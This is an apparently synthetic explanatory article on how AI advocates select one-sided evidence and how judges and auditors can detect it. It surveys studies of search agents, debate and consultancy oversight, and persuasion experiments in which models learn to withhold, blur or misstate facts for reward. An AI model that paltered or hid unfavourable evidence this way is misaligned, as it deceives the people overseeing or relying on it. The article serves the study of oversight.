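# How AI advocates select one-sided evidence, and how judges can detect it

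## What one-sided evidence retrieval is

One-sided evidence retrieval means searching for, opening or citing documents according to whether they help an assigned position. Lawyers, lobbyists and scientists with a theory to defend have long done this. It now concerns AI too, because language models have search tools and researchers have begun assigning them to argue a case before a person or another model. A model in that role can leave its reader with a false belief even if every sentence it writes is true and every source it cites exists.

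The advocate is the AI system that argues for a position and finds and cites evidence for it. The judge is the person or model that decides the question after reading what advocates present. The auditor checks how the advocate selected its evidence, and may be the judge or another person or model. The evidence pool is all the documents relevant to the question that a thorough search could find, and the shown set is the documents that the advocate presents to the judge. Nobody has the whole evidence pool, so the auditor works with a reference pool, which is the part of the evidence pool that the auditor's own searches have found.

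One existing system of this kind is *SAMVAD* (Devadiga, Shetty and Agarwal, 2025), which simulates an Indian criminal court with language models. Its advocates are a prosecution agent and a defence agent, and each searches a database of the constitution, the penal code and the code of criminal procedure for passages that support its own side. Five adjudicator agents then act as judges and deliberate on a verdict. The evaluation covered response times, agreement among the adjudicators and how often their statements mentioned the key facts of the case, but not what either advocate had left out.

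### How a model searches and cites

A language model without a search tool answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation gives it documents when someone asks a question. The model first writes a query, such as "treatment X relapse trial". A search engine returns a ranked list, usually with a title and a line or two of text for each result. The model opens some results and reads them, then either writes another query or stops. Finally, it writes an answer and cites sources for its statements.

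Developers can give such a model simple instructions. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how the presentation of documents affects whether a model cites them, the model must search before it answers, may search at most three times per turn, and should try better queries if the results are thin. It must cite a source for every factual sentence and may cite only sources that the search returned. A model could follow all of these rules and still cite only evidence that supports one side.

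Each step also depends on the ones before it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, describe how an early document that supports a claim can lead a model to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before finding any counter-evidence. This can happen even to a model that has no side to argue, so an advocate's instructions act on a search process that can already become one-sided by accident.

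### Four faults in cited evidence

Suppose an advocate has to argue that a medicine, treatment X, prevents relapse. The crudest way to cheat is to cite a trial that nobody ran. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Depending on the model, between 3% and 13% of the addresses neither worked nor appeared in the archive, so they had probably never existed. When three models could check their own citations with a small program, the share of dead addresses in their answers fell below 1%.

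An advocate can also cite a real trial but misreport its results. Human authors often make this mistake, called quotation error, which *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) defines as a reference that does not support the author's claim. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that only 81.2% of 3,347 citations in eight psychology journals were accurate and that a quarter of 250 citations in leading science journals contained an error. To find such errors, a checker compares the citing sentence with the source and decides whether the source supports it, contradicts it or does not settle the matter. Huang and colleagues trained language models to do this.

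Quoting out of context is harder to catch. The advocate copies a sentence exactly but leaves out the conditions it depends on. "Relapse fell by half" might describe only a subgroup of adolescents, or a result that the researchers withdraw in the next paragraph. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) documents a similar fault in search agents that had no side to argue. They found true evidence about a related question and used its answer for the question they had been given. A word-for-word comparison won't catch an out-of-context quotation, so the checker has to read the surrounding text to see whether it concerns the same patients and the same outcome as the claim.

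Finally, the advocate can cite only real trials, report each one correctly and in context, and leave out those with contrary results. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) uses the everyday name for this practice, cherry-picking, and lists one-sidedness, argument by half-truth and case-making as older names.

A reader who compares each citation with its source carefully enough will find any invention, misreporting or quoting out of context. This check cannot detect one-sided selection, because the evidence of it is in documents the advocate did not cite, so a one-sided set of citations can pass every check.

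Jaradat and her colleagues express this in set notation for news stories. Let I be the important statements about an event, gathered from every outlet that covered it, and let d be the statements in one article. The article's omissions are I − d, the important statements it lacks. A reader cannot work out I from the article alone, so they have to find the other accounts.

Automatic scoring of AI answers can also miss one-sided retrieval. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, note that common measures give higher scores to answers that agree with the documents the model retrieved, so an answer that faithfully restates a one-sided set can score well. Xiao and colleagues likewise distinguish whether citations are correct from whether the search gave a representative view of the available documents.

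Checking citations one at a time misses selection, and it can also miss citations that depend on the same source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 256 search runs whose answers had all passed a verifier. In 85 of them, the cited support was not independent because several web addresses led back to too few original sources. An advocate could present three reports of a single trial as three trials.

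### When selection misleads the judge

An advocate has to select evidence, because whoever assigns a position asks for the best case for it. Courts ask the same of lawyers. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, a lawyer may not offer evidence they know to be false, but need not give the court an impartial account. According to the official comment, this is because the court expects the opposing party to present the other side.

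The rule changes when the opposing party is absent, as in an application for a temporary restraining order. The lawyer must then disclose every material fact they know that the judge needs to make an informed decision, including facts that hurt the client. A legal commentary on such hearings, *IV. Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, describes the judge as "wholly dependent on the lawyer who appears". An omission that would be ordinary advocacy with the opposing party present is misconduct here, because the judge has no other way to learn the missing facts.

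Research on AI oversight uses two set-ups that match these courtrooms fairly closely. In consultancy, one advocate argues for an assigned answer and nobody argues against it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline in which the judge can question the advocate, who has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. In debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers before the same judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, reasoning that a false claim should be harder to defend than to refute when the opponent is equally able.

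*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure as consultancy in everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Consultancy is also the set-up with the fewest checks on omissions. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judges had not read the story in question. They saw only human advocates' arguments and short excerpts, which the software marked as verbatim so that nobody could forge one. Even so, 52% of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence.

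One-sided evidence misleads a judge who mistakes a selected set for a fair sample, so it matters how the advocate describes its list. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a misleading impression, and distinguishes it from passively omitting information. An advocate palters if it presents nine hand-picked successes as "the research on treatment X". If it presents them as "the case for treatment X", it has at least warned the judge, who can then give the list less weight.

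A one-sided search can also give an accurate picture of the evidence. If nine-tenths of all trials of treatment X were favourable, an advocate who showed ten trials, nine of them favourable, would represent the evidence accurately, however partisan the search. The term "one-sided retrieval" therefore describes what the advocate did, and whether it misled anyone also depends on the full pool of evidence.

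### Other causes of a lopsided list

One-sided evidence does not prove that the advocate chose it for the side it supports. The literature may already have been one-sided because of publication bias, in which studies are missing because of the direction of their results, or citation bias, in which studies are cited more often because of that direction. Both biases can make the results of even a neutral search one-sided.

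Somebody may also have slanted the collection of documents being searched. Yang and colleagues took a database covering 210 controversial questions and added documents that were factually correct but argued only one side. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of those on a topic, all four models they tested, none of which was acting as an advocate, gave answers that shifted towards the favoured side.

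The search engine's ranking also influences which documents an agent reads and what it answers. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a first page of results containing the same three documents, and swapped only the positions of the document supporting the right answer and the one supporting a wrong answer. In nine of the ten models, they detected an increase in wrong answers when the misleading document came first. Xiao, Wang and colleagues ran a public research agent on fixed sets of documents, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents ranked first. They scored each document from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). The average score of the first two documents the agent read differed by 0.58 between the two rankings.

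In practice, ranking and choice can't be fully separated, because the advocate writes the query. A search for "treatment X success" will bring up a different first page from a search for "treatment X relapse trial", and the engine is only partly responsible for the difference. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs the search record, which logs the queries sent, results returned, documents opened and documents cited. A second search can recover a published trial that the advocate passed over or that a poor ranking buried, but not the results of an unpublished trial.

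### Ten trials of treatment X

Suppose the advocate for treatment X is as careful as possible. It claims that the treatment prevents relapse and cites ten trials, nine favourable and one unfavourable. The trials are real and independent of one another, and the advocate reports all of them correctly and in context.

The one unfavourable trial makes the list look candid, and it would also let the list pass at least one published test. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of commercial AI search and research tools, usefully measures one-sidedness separately from citation accuracy. But it does not count an answer as one-sided if the answer includes both a statement for and a statement against, so an answer that mentions the tenth trial would pass.

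If a favourable trial scores +1 and an unfavourable one −1, the average over the shown set is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which looks like strong support. This scoring is a cruder version of the scale that Xiao, Wang and colleagues use. But the average over the evidence pool is what matters, and the same ten citations could come from pools with very different averages. If the pool has 12 trials, ten favourable and two unfavourable, its average is about 0.67, and the advocate has exaggerated a little. If it has 40, with 18 favourable and 22 unfavourable, its average is −0.1, and most trials point the other way.

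An advocate could cite nine favourable trials and one unfavourable trial from either pool, so the judge cannot tell which pool they came from, even by checking all ten citations flawlessly. The judge does not know how many trials of treatment X exist, how the others came out, or how the advocate found these ten. The advocate may have cited everything that a neutral query returned, or it may have searched for successes, opened thirty reports and kept the ones that suited its case.

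## Where in the search the selection happens, and how often it has been measured

Findings that hurt an AI advocate's case can be left out at five points. The advocate's query may not match the trial that reported them, or the search engine may omit the trial from the results. The advocate may see the trial listed but not open it, or open it but not cite it. It may also cite the trial but leave out the unfavourable findings. Researchers have measured selection at most of these points, but seldom in a model that both had a side to argue and did its own searching. Some studies let the model search but gave it only a slanted question or a wrong guess at the answer, while others assigned it a side but supplied all the material.

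### The five stages in the treatment X case

The larger pool of trials of treatment X contains 18 favourable and 22 unfavourable ones. Suppose the advocate's search record survives. Its queries returned 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable trials. The advocate opened 12 favourable and 2 unfavourable trials, and cited 9 favourable and 1 unfavourable. Of the 21 unfavourable trials it did not cite, 14 never appeared in its results, 6 appeared but it did not open them, and 1 it read and withheld. A duty to disclose every adverse trial it had read would therefore add only that last trial.

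Most of the loss in this example comes from the query. "Treatment X success" matches reports that announce a success and can easily miss one called "Treatment X and placebo: no difference at twelve months". Some search tools also let the user ask for evidence on one side. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) examines models that match texts by meaning and take an instruction with the topic, such as "Find evidence backing" or "Find evidence refuting". If a tool follows such instructions well, an advocate could ask for supporting evidence and never see a contrary trial.

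Loaded queries may matter less on ordinary search engines. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025) compared neutral and negative queries on LGBTIQ+ issues in Germany, France and the UK. For queries about topics, the wording only slightly changed the average political leaning of Google and Bing results. For queries about named people, negative wording shifted results to the left on every engine tested. A source's political leaning is a rough proxy for what a document argues, so the small effect for topics does not show that loaded queries are harmless.

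The results also depend on the search engine. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that engines that summarize their sources are less consistent than traditional search when someone repeats a query, and more sensitive to the query's syntax. An auditor who reruns the advocate's query may therefore get different trials even if the advocate recorded everything honestly.

At the opening stage, the advocate chooses which results to open from only a title and a line or two of text. If the snippet reads "no significant difference in relapse", the advocate can skip the trial without learning how large or careful it was. At the citing stage, it has read a trial of 600 patients that found no benefit and a trial of 40 patients that found a large one, and it cites only the second. At the write-up stage, it cites an unfavourable trial but describes it as "one study with mixed results" and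 omits that more of the treated patients relapsed.

### A wrong guess planted before the search

Xiao and Yu, whose November 2026 paper also contains the experiment on the order of search results, followed models through these stages one at a time to see what happens when the user has already suggested a wrong answer. No model had a side to defend. The user named a candidate answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check it.

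For this test, a program generated 200 small fictional worlds, each with a question and at most a few dozen documents. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time support the right author, Dagny Vantiel, three later records support the wrong one, Maren Corvane, and the remaining documents are irrelevant. Since the names are invented, a model cannot answer from memory. The program labeled each document as it wrote it, so the researchers could tell exactly when a model had counter-evidence, meaning a document that supports the right answer, in its search results or open to read.

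Each model could make eight tool calls in total, using a keyword search that returned up to three titles with snippets and a tool that opened one document in full. Xiao and Yu ran every world with and without the wrong guess and compared the two. They tested ten models but left Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison because too many of its responses were missing. The table gives the losses for the other nine in percentage points, with gains shown as negative numbers.

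| Model | Loss of accuracy | Fall in counter-evidence returned | Fall in counter-evidence opened | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Results returned |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Results returned |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Documents opened |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | After opening |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | After opening |
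| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | After opening |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | No loss detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | No loss detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | No loss detected |

Luna's searches returned at least one document supporting the right answer in 76% of worlds when the user offered no guess, but in only 20.5% when the user offered one. In the 41 worlds where Luna opened such a document, it gave the planted answer only 12% of the time, so the problem was almost entirely in its searches. With a guess, Qwen3-Next's results still included counter-evidence in 66% of worlds, but it opened that evidence in only 39% of those, compared with 77% without a guess.

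MiniMax, by contrast, opened counter-evidence in about two-thirds of the worlds and still gave the planted answer in 45% of them. However, Xiao and Yu assigned models to the "after opening" category by default if their accuracy fell and neither earlier stage showed a drop of at least 20 points. MiniMax also opened somewhat less counter-evidence than before.

The three Claude models at the bottom of the table showed no detectable loss. For Opus 5, the 95% confidence interval excludes a loss of one point or more. A planted guess therefore does not distort every model's search, and a figure measured on one model is weak evidence about another.

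#### Preference or echo

With the wrong guess in the prompt, the share of Luna's queries that contained the guessed name rose from 14% to 79%. The search tool ranks documents by matching words, so a query with "Maren Corvane" in it brings up documents about Maren Corvane. In the same comparison, the share of result pages with more documents for the wrong answer than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%. Luna may have been looking for evidence that supported the guess, but a simpler explanation is that it copied the user's words into its queries and got supporting documents as a result. Xiao and Yu point out that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

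The damage to the judge is the same whether the model is echoing the wording it was given or acting on a preference, but the remedy differs. Rewording the query would fix an echo, but it would do less about a preference that also affects which results the model opens. The same ambiguity arises for an advocate for treatment X, because the claim it must defend contains the words "prevents relapse", and those words will end up in its queries.

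The models may also have treated the user as reliable, or tended to agree with users, rather than favoured a hypothesis as such. When the researchers instead asked each model to state its own guess before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's change, an improvement, was detectable. But the models' guesses also differed from the users' in content and correctness, so this comparison cannot show whether the source of the guess explains the different results.

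#### Two instructions that were meant to help

Xiao and Yu then added one of two sentences to the instructions of six models, with the wrong guess still in place. The first was an instruction to search explicitly for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was an instruction to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen.

The first instruction worked very well for the models that had failed in the search. The share of worlds in which Sol opened counter-evidence rose by 39.5 points, and Sol regained 40.0 of the 42 points of accuracy it had lost. Luna regained 30.0 points and Qwen3-Next 23.0. With the second instruction, Sol regained 21.0 points, Luna 16.5 and Qwen3-Next only 1.5. The second instruction depends on the model having seen more than one candidate, so it helps little when the model's queries did not return the alternative.

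GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points under the first instruction, which was to look for evidence against its hypothesis, although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. It had already been opening those documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. Under the same instruction, MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. The second instruction lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points. Sonnet 4.6, which had lost no accuracy to begin with, barely changed under either instruction.

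Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory and did not establish why MiniMax got worse. The result still limits what an auditor can conclude from a search record, because an advocate may open sources on both sides without giving weight to both.

The worlds are also much simpler than a medical literature. The typical document is 17 or 18 words long, the snippet often shows which answer it supports, and each question has one right answer. An unfavourable trial of treatment X may run to thirty pages and disagree with the other trials only about patients over sixty. Models could do better with such material because it gives them more to reason about, or worse because it gives them more excuses to set a trial aside.

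### Tests that can only agree

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used a task with no search engine, so word matching could not account for a preference for confirming evidence. The task comes from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and is told that they fit a hidden rule. To find the rule, the player proposes other triples and is told whether each one fits.

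Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12, which agrees with the guess, or 1, 2, 3, which contradicts it. If the hidden rule is "any increasing numbers", both triples fit it, but only the second shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that agreed with it, so a lower ratio means more confirmation bias.

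Each of eleven model configurations played 80 games of up to 45 turns. Every configuration made more agreeing tests than contradicting ones, with the ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests ranging from 0.14 to 0.72. At 0.14, about one test in eight could contradict the guess. Success in finding the rule ranged from 6% to 73%, and configurations with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. Yet letting a model reason at length before answering raised its success without raising its ratio, so confirmation bias was only part of the difficulty.

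Two remedies first designed for people helped. In one, the model is told to vary its last triple towards an opposite. In the other, it is told to work out two complementary rules at once, so that a triple that doesn't fit the first fits the second. Average success rose from 42% to 56% in the six configurations that reason before answering. In models that answer directly, the two-rule method often lowered success, and Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 33% to 10%.

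The models in this study had no assigned side and no user to please. They were testing their own guesses in a game that rewarded finding the truth, and they still mostly ran tests that fit those guesses. An advocate for treatment X has less reason than these models to run a search that could find evidence against X. The comparison isn't exact, and a test that fits a guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower than the guess, as Jhaveri and colleagues note. Similarly, a search for successes can weaken an advocate's case if it finds only one small trial.

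### Leaning questions put to commercial research tools

These experiments measure parts of a search under controlled conditions. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, examines what users of finished products receive. It tested commercial search tools and "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly and write a long report, on 168 debate questions. The questions came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and many lean one way, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The tools were not instructed to argue for a question's slant.

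The researchers split each answer into statements and had a language model label each one as for, against or neutral towards the position implied in the question. They counted an answer as one-sided if it had no statements for the position or none against it. As of August 27, 2025, the share of one-sided answers from deep research modes was 54.7% for GPT-5, 63.1% for both YouChat and Perplexity, 80.1% for Gemini and 94.8% for Copilot's Think Deeper. For GPT-5 with ordinary web search, it was 69.7%.

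These rates are high for such a lenient test, which an answer with twenty statements for and one against would pass. The test can also fail a fair answer when nobody has a serious argument for the other side, though that should be rare for questions from a site that lists arguments for both sides.

The products are harder to rank because their reports differ in how many relevant statements they contain. Across all 303 questions in the audit, Gemini's reports averaged roughly three relevant statements each (12.4% of about 24), and Copilot's had about five. With so few, all of them can easily fall on one side. GPT-5's deep research reports averaged well over 100 relevant statements, yet more than half of its answers to the debate questions had none for one of the sides.

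In the audit, GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite framings of the same debate, which suggests that the wording of the question influenced the answers. The wording could have affected the search queries, the choice of documents or the writing. The audit does not show at which of these stages the opposing evidence was left out, because the researchers had only the finished answers and their listed sources.

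### Facts kept and dropped in the write-up

Researchers can isolate the last stage by holding the sources fixed and comparing them with what the model wrote. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Answer Bubbles* as part of an audit of 11,000 real search queries, with no side assigned and no slant added. Summaries drew disproportionately on Wikipedia and on longer sources. They under-represented social media posts and negatively framed sources, even ones that the system had cited. If that pattern holds for medical reports, a summary would play down the trials in which treatment X failed even when the model had not been assigned a side.

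GPT-4o mini also hedged less when it used search. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of its text without search and 1.5% with search. They made up 1.0% of Google's AI Overviews, but those come from a different model, so only the first two figures are directly comparable. For treatment X, hedging less means writing "reduces relapse" instead of "may reduce relapse in some patients".

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) proposes a finer measure for political news. A model receives three articles on the same event, from the left, the centre and the right, and writes one answer. A second model breaks the answer into single facts and computes, for each article, the share of its slanted facts that the answer repeats. If one side's share is higher, the answer has amplified that side even though the model had all three articles. The same calculation would work for a model summarising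 favourable and unfavourable trials together.

#### Summaries written for a legal role

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, did assign sides. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. The models summarised each criminal case as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence attorney and with no role. In private cases, the attorneys represented the plaintiff and the respondent. The prompt contained the whole judgment, so the models did no searching and any selection had to happen in the write-up.

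Two further models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, then did the scoring. They listed the facts in the judgment, labelled each as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, and checked whether the summary included it. From these counts Cho and colleagues computed the favourability gap:

favourability gap = (favourable facts included ÷ favourable facts available) − (unfavourable facts included ÷ unfavourable facts available)

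A gap of 0 means the summary kept the same share of each kind, and a gap of 1 means it kept everything favourable and nothing unfavourable. The formula also works for trials. The advocate for treatment X cited 9 of the 18 favourable trials and 1 of the 22 unfavourable ones in the pool of 40, a gap of 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. In the pool of 12, the same list would have covered 9 of the 10 favourable trials and 1 of the 2 unfavourable ones, a gap of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The gaps are close, but the list badly misrepresents the first pool and only slightly exaggerates the second, so a judge cannot tell from the gap alone how misleading a list is.

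The gaps for facts in the Swiss summaries were far smaller. A positive number means a gap in favour of the defence in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private cases.

| Role given to the model | Gap as scored by GPT-4o | Gap as scored by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal: defence attorney | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Criminal: prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Criminal: judge | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Criminal: no role | 0.047 | 0.048 |
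| Private: plaintiff's attorney | 0.022 | −0.019 |
| Private: respondent's attorney | 0.006 | −0.044 |
| Private: judge | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Private: no role | 0.032 | −0.040 |

A defence attorney's summary kept between one and four percentage points more of the favourable facts than of the unfavourable ones. The results also varied with the combination of models used, often by more than this gap. In criminal cases, the summaries written without a role scored higher than those written for the defence. Cho and colleagues suggest that an untailored summary may already favour the party seeking relief or defending itself.

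That result shows that a gap of zero does not reliably indicate neutrality. If the favourable facts in a judgment are more important, a fair summary will include more of them. Comparing opposed roles on the same judgments avoids this problem. The defence's gap exceeded the prosecutor's by 0.011 on one scorer and 0.022 on the other, and the plaintiff's exceeded the respondent's by 0.016 and 0.025. These differences are small, but all four are in the expected direction. For the court's legal reasoning, which the researchers scored in the same way, the defence's gap exceeded the prosecutor's by about 0.07 on both scorers.

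Human readers saw a much stronger slant. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries, to be favourable to the defence. The sample is small and the annotators agreed only moderately, but the difference they saw is far larger than gaps of a few hundredths.

The prompts are one possible explanation. Under them, the attorneys had to set out the arguments that helped the client, then anticipate and rebut the other side's. A rebuttal has to mention the unfavourable fact, and the scoring counts a fact as included wherever it appears in the summary, even in a clause that dismisses it. An advocate that mentions an unfavourable trial of treatment X to belittle it would also score well on the favourability gap.

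### Models rewarded for persuading

The lawyers in the Swiss study were given a role but no reward for persuading anyone. Other researchers have rewarded successful persuaders, using a theory called Bayesian persuasion that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this theory, a sender knows the facts and wants the receiver to act in a certain way. The receiver knows how the sender chooses what to reveal, and responds rationally.

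In the standard example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. If the prosecutor revealed everything, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. Suppose the prosecutor instead presents a damning case against every guilty defendant and against a share q of the innocent ones. The chance that a defendant facing such a case is guilty is then

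0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7q)

which equals exactly 50% when q is 3/7. The judge convicts everyone who faces a damning case, or 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Partial disclosure has doubled the number of convictions, even though the judge knows the prosecutor's policy and reasons perfectly.

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game in ordinary prose. In the courtroom version, the prosecutor chose which existing evidence to present. In another version, a professor wrote recommendation letters for strong and weak students and gained from every hire. The models' weights stayed fixed while an algorithm tried different prompts for the sender and the receiver and kept those that improved each one's payoff.

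The senders learned a mixed policy close to the theoretical one. They told the truth when it helped them, and in some of the other cases they withheld it, blurred it or misstated it. The researchers initially expected safety-trained models to need help concealing things, so they added a step in which another model scored how well a message hid the facts and the sender revised it. Removing this step changed little. In a version with repeated rounds, where the receiver remembered earlier messages and could stop believing them, deception rose and fell before settling at a fairly low level.

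The sender had a side in this experiment, because only one outcome rewarded it. But the main score counted how often it described an innocent defendant as guilty or a weak student as strong, which combined outright falsehoods with misleading omissions. The experiment therefore shows that rewards alone can lead a model to conceal facts, but not how much a model would conceal if it had to keep every statement true.

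Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also changed the model's weights. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, to train one language model, the sender, to move another, the receiver, towards a given position on a debate topic. The reward depended on the receiver's final position and gave no credit for a complete account. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, learned to persuade about as well as much larger ones, and its advantage carried over to receivers it had not trained against. Cheng and You report that revealing part of the information often worked better than revealing all or none of it.

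Both studies gave the sender the facts in its prompt, so they cover only the stages after a document is open. If an advocate that had to search for evidence were rewarded in the same way, the reward would also shape its queries. An advocate that won more often after searching for "treatment X success" would learn to use that query more often, even if no one told it to avoid the failures.

### Advocates that search for their own side

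Some AI systems already retrieve evidence for an assigned side, and their designers tend to openly ask for one-sided evidence. *R-Debater* (2025), which generates debate speeches, takes a stance as input, draws keywords from the debate so far and searches a database for material relevant to that stance. In a debate experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) told its debaters to prioritise sources with strong evidence for their own stance.

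*LabourCrew* (2026) instead has a separate part of the system retrieve documents before the argument begins. A counsel for the worker and a counsel for the employer then argue over labour law using the same documents, and neither has a tool to search for more. Each side can still choose what to cite and how to present it, and the employer's counsel looks through the shared set for exceptions that defeat the worker's claim. But neither side can keep a document out of the set through the way it words a query. If the shared search was poor, both sides miss the same documents.

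No published study appears to have given advocates a side and a search tool and then counted the favourable and unfavourable documents they retrieved, opened and cited. Xiao and Yu's figures come from models that a user had nudged, and Cho and colleagues' figures come from models that were given all the evidence, so neither set gives a rate for an advocate that searches.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain at some stages. A model that searches only to confirm a guess may stop before it finds any counter-evidence, as Luna did. But an advocate that is likely to face a rebuttal has reason to look for the other side's best trials, read them closely and prepare an answer. It might open more unfavourable trials of treatment X than a neutral researcher would, and still cite only one of them.

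## What studies of human authors found about selective citation

Since the 1980s, researchers have counted the studies that human authors leave out, looking for citation bias, a preference for citing studies because of the direction of their results. This method requires only a set of documents, a label for the direction of each result and a record of who cited what, so it would also work on an AI advocate's citations. The findings also describe the literature an advocate searches, because human citation habits have already made some studies easier to find than others.

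### How to measure citation bias

Gøtzsche's *Citation bias* (2021), a short history of the subject, describes his 1987 comparison of the trials that authors cited with those they could have cited. He gathered every double-blind trial he could find, published or not, that compared anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. For each trial report, he calculated the share of its references to similar trials that favoured the newer drug. He then compared this with the share among all articles on the same two drugs published more than two years earlier.

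The references leaned towards the new drug in 44 reports, against it in 22, and neither way in 10. Chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 44 to 22, so the reports as a group were biased towards the drug. But a third of the reports with a lean leaned against it, so one lopsided reference list is weak evidence about the person who wrote it.

Later researchers examined single citations instead of whole lists. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, worked in four steps:

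1. They fixed the set of citable studies by searching one database under a protocol they had published beforehand, and kept 169 publications. They did not add articles from reference lists, because those are the ones that somebody has already cited.
2. They coded each publication by its result, and recorded its design, sample size, journal and authors.
3. They listed every potential citation, meaning every pair in which one publication was available before the authors of the other submitted theirs. There were 12,432 such pairs, and the authors had made 808 of the citations, or 6.5%.
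4. They used a regression to estimate whether a study's result predicted which potential citations became real ones.

The regression gives an odds ratio, which is the odds that an author cites a positive study divided by the odds for a negative one. A ratio of 1 means that the result made no difference.

Positive and negative studies may also differ in other ways that affect citation. Large trials deserve more citations than small ones, and authors may prefer recent work. Gøtzsche describes a 1995 study of reviews of pneumococcal vaccines. In those reviews, trials that did not support the vaccine were twice as likely to be cited as trials that did. This may reflect a preference for newer trials rather than bias against the vaccine, since all seven adult trials published before 1980 supported it and six of the seven later ones did not.

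Deciding whether to adjust for the journal is harder. Gøtzsche reports that Jannot and colleagues examined 458 articles in 2013 and found that statistically significant studies had twice as many citations as the others. The difference disappeared once they adjusted for the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite the journal. But prestigious journals may be more willing to accept positive results. If so, positive results attract more citations partly because they appear in those journals, and adjusting for impact factor removes part of the effect that the researchers set out to measure. The adjusted result therefore does not necessarily clear the citing authors of bias.

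The adjusted figure is better for judging whether authors preferred positive results among equally prominent studies, while the unadjusted figure is better for judging how distorted a picture readers received. A reader who never hears of a negative trial is equally misinformed whether an author or a journal editor passed it over.

### Four trials of fat-controlled diets

Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, studied a literature small enough for any reviewer to cite in full. Between 1965 and 1968, four randomised trials tested whether changing dietary fat protected people who had already had a heart attack. The Oslo trial found fewer repeat heart attacks and less angina, but no significant difference in total deaths, and its author took the results as support for the diet. The researchers who ran the other three concluded that their results were evidence against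 it.

No other trial that met Leng's criteria appeared before 1984, when a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended that nearly everyone eat less fat. Leng found 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 that cited at least one of the four trials and discussed the diet's effect on heart disease or deaths. Based on what each review said about the trial evidence, he classified 28 as supportive of the diet, 17 as unsupportive and 17 as neutral.

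Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 (82%) cited only the Oslo trial. Of the other five, four cited one or two of the unsupportive trials and one cited all three. Only one neutral review cited Oslo alone, while six cited all four trials.

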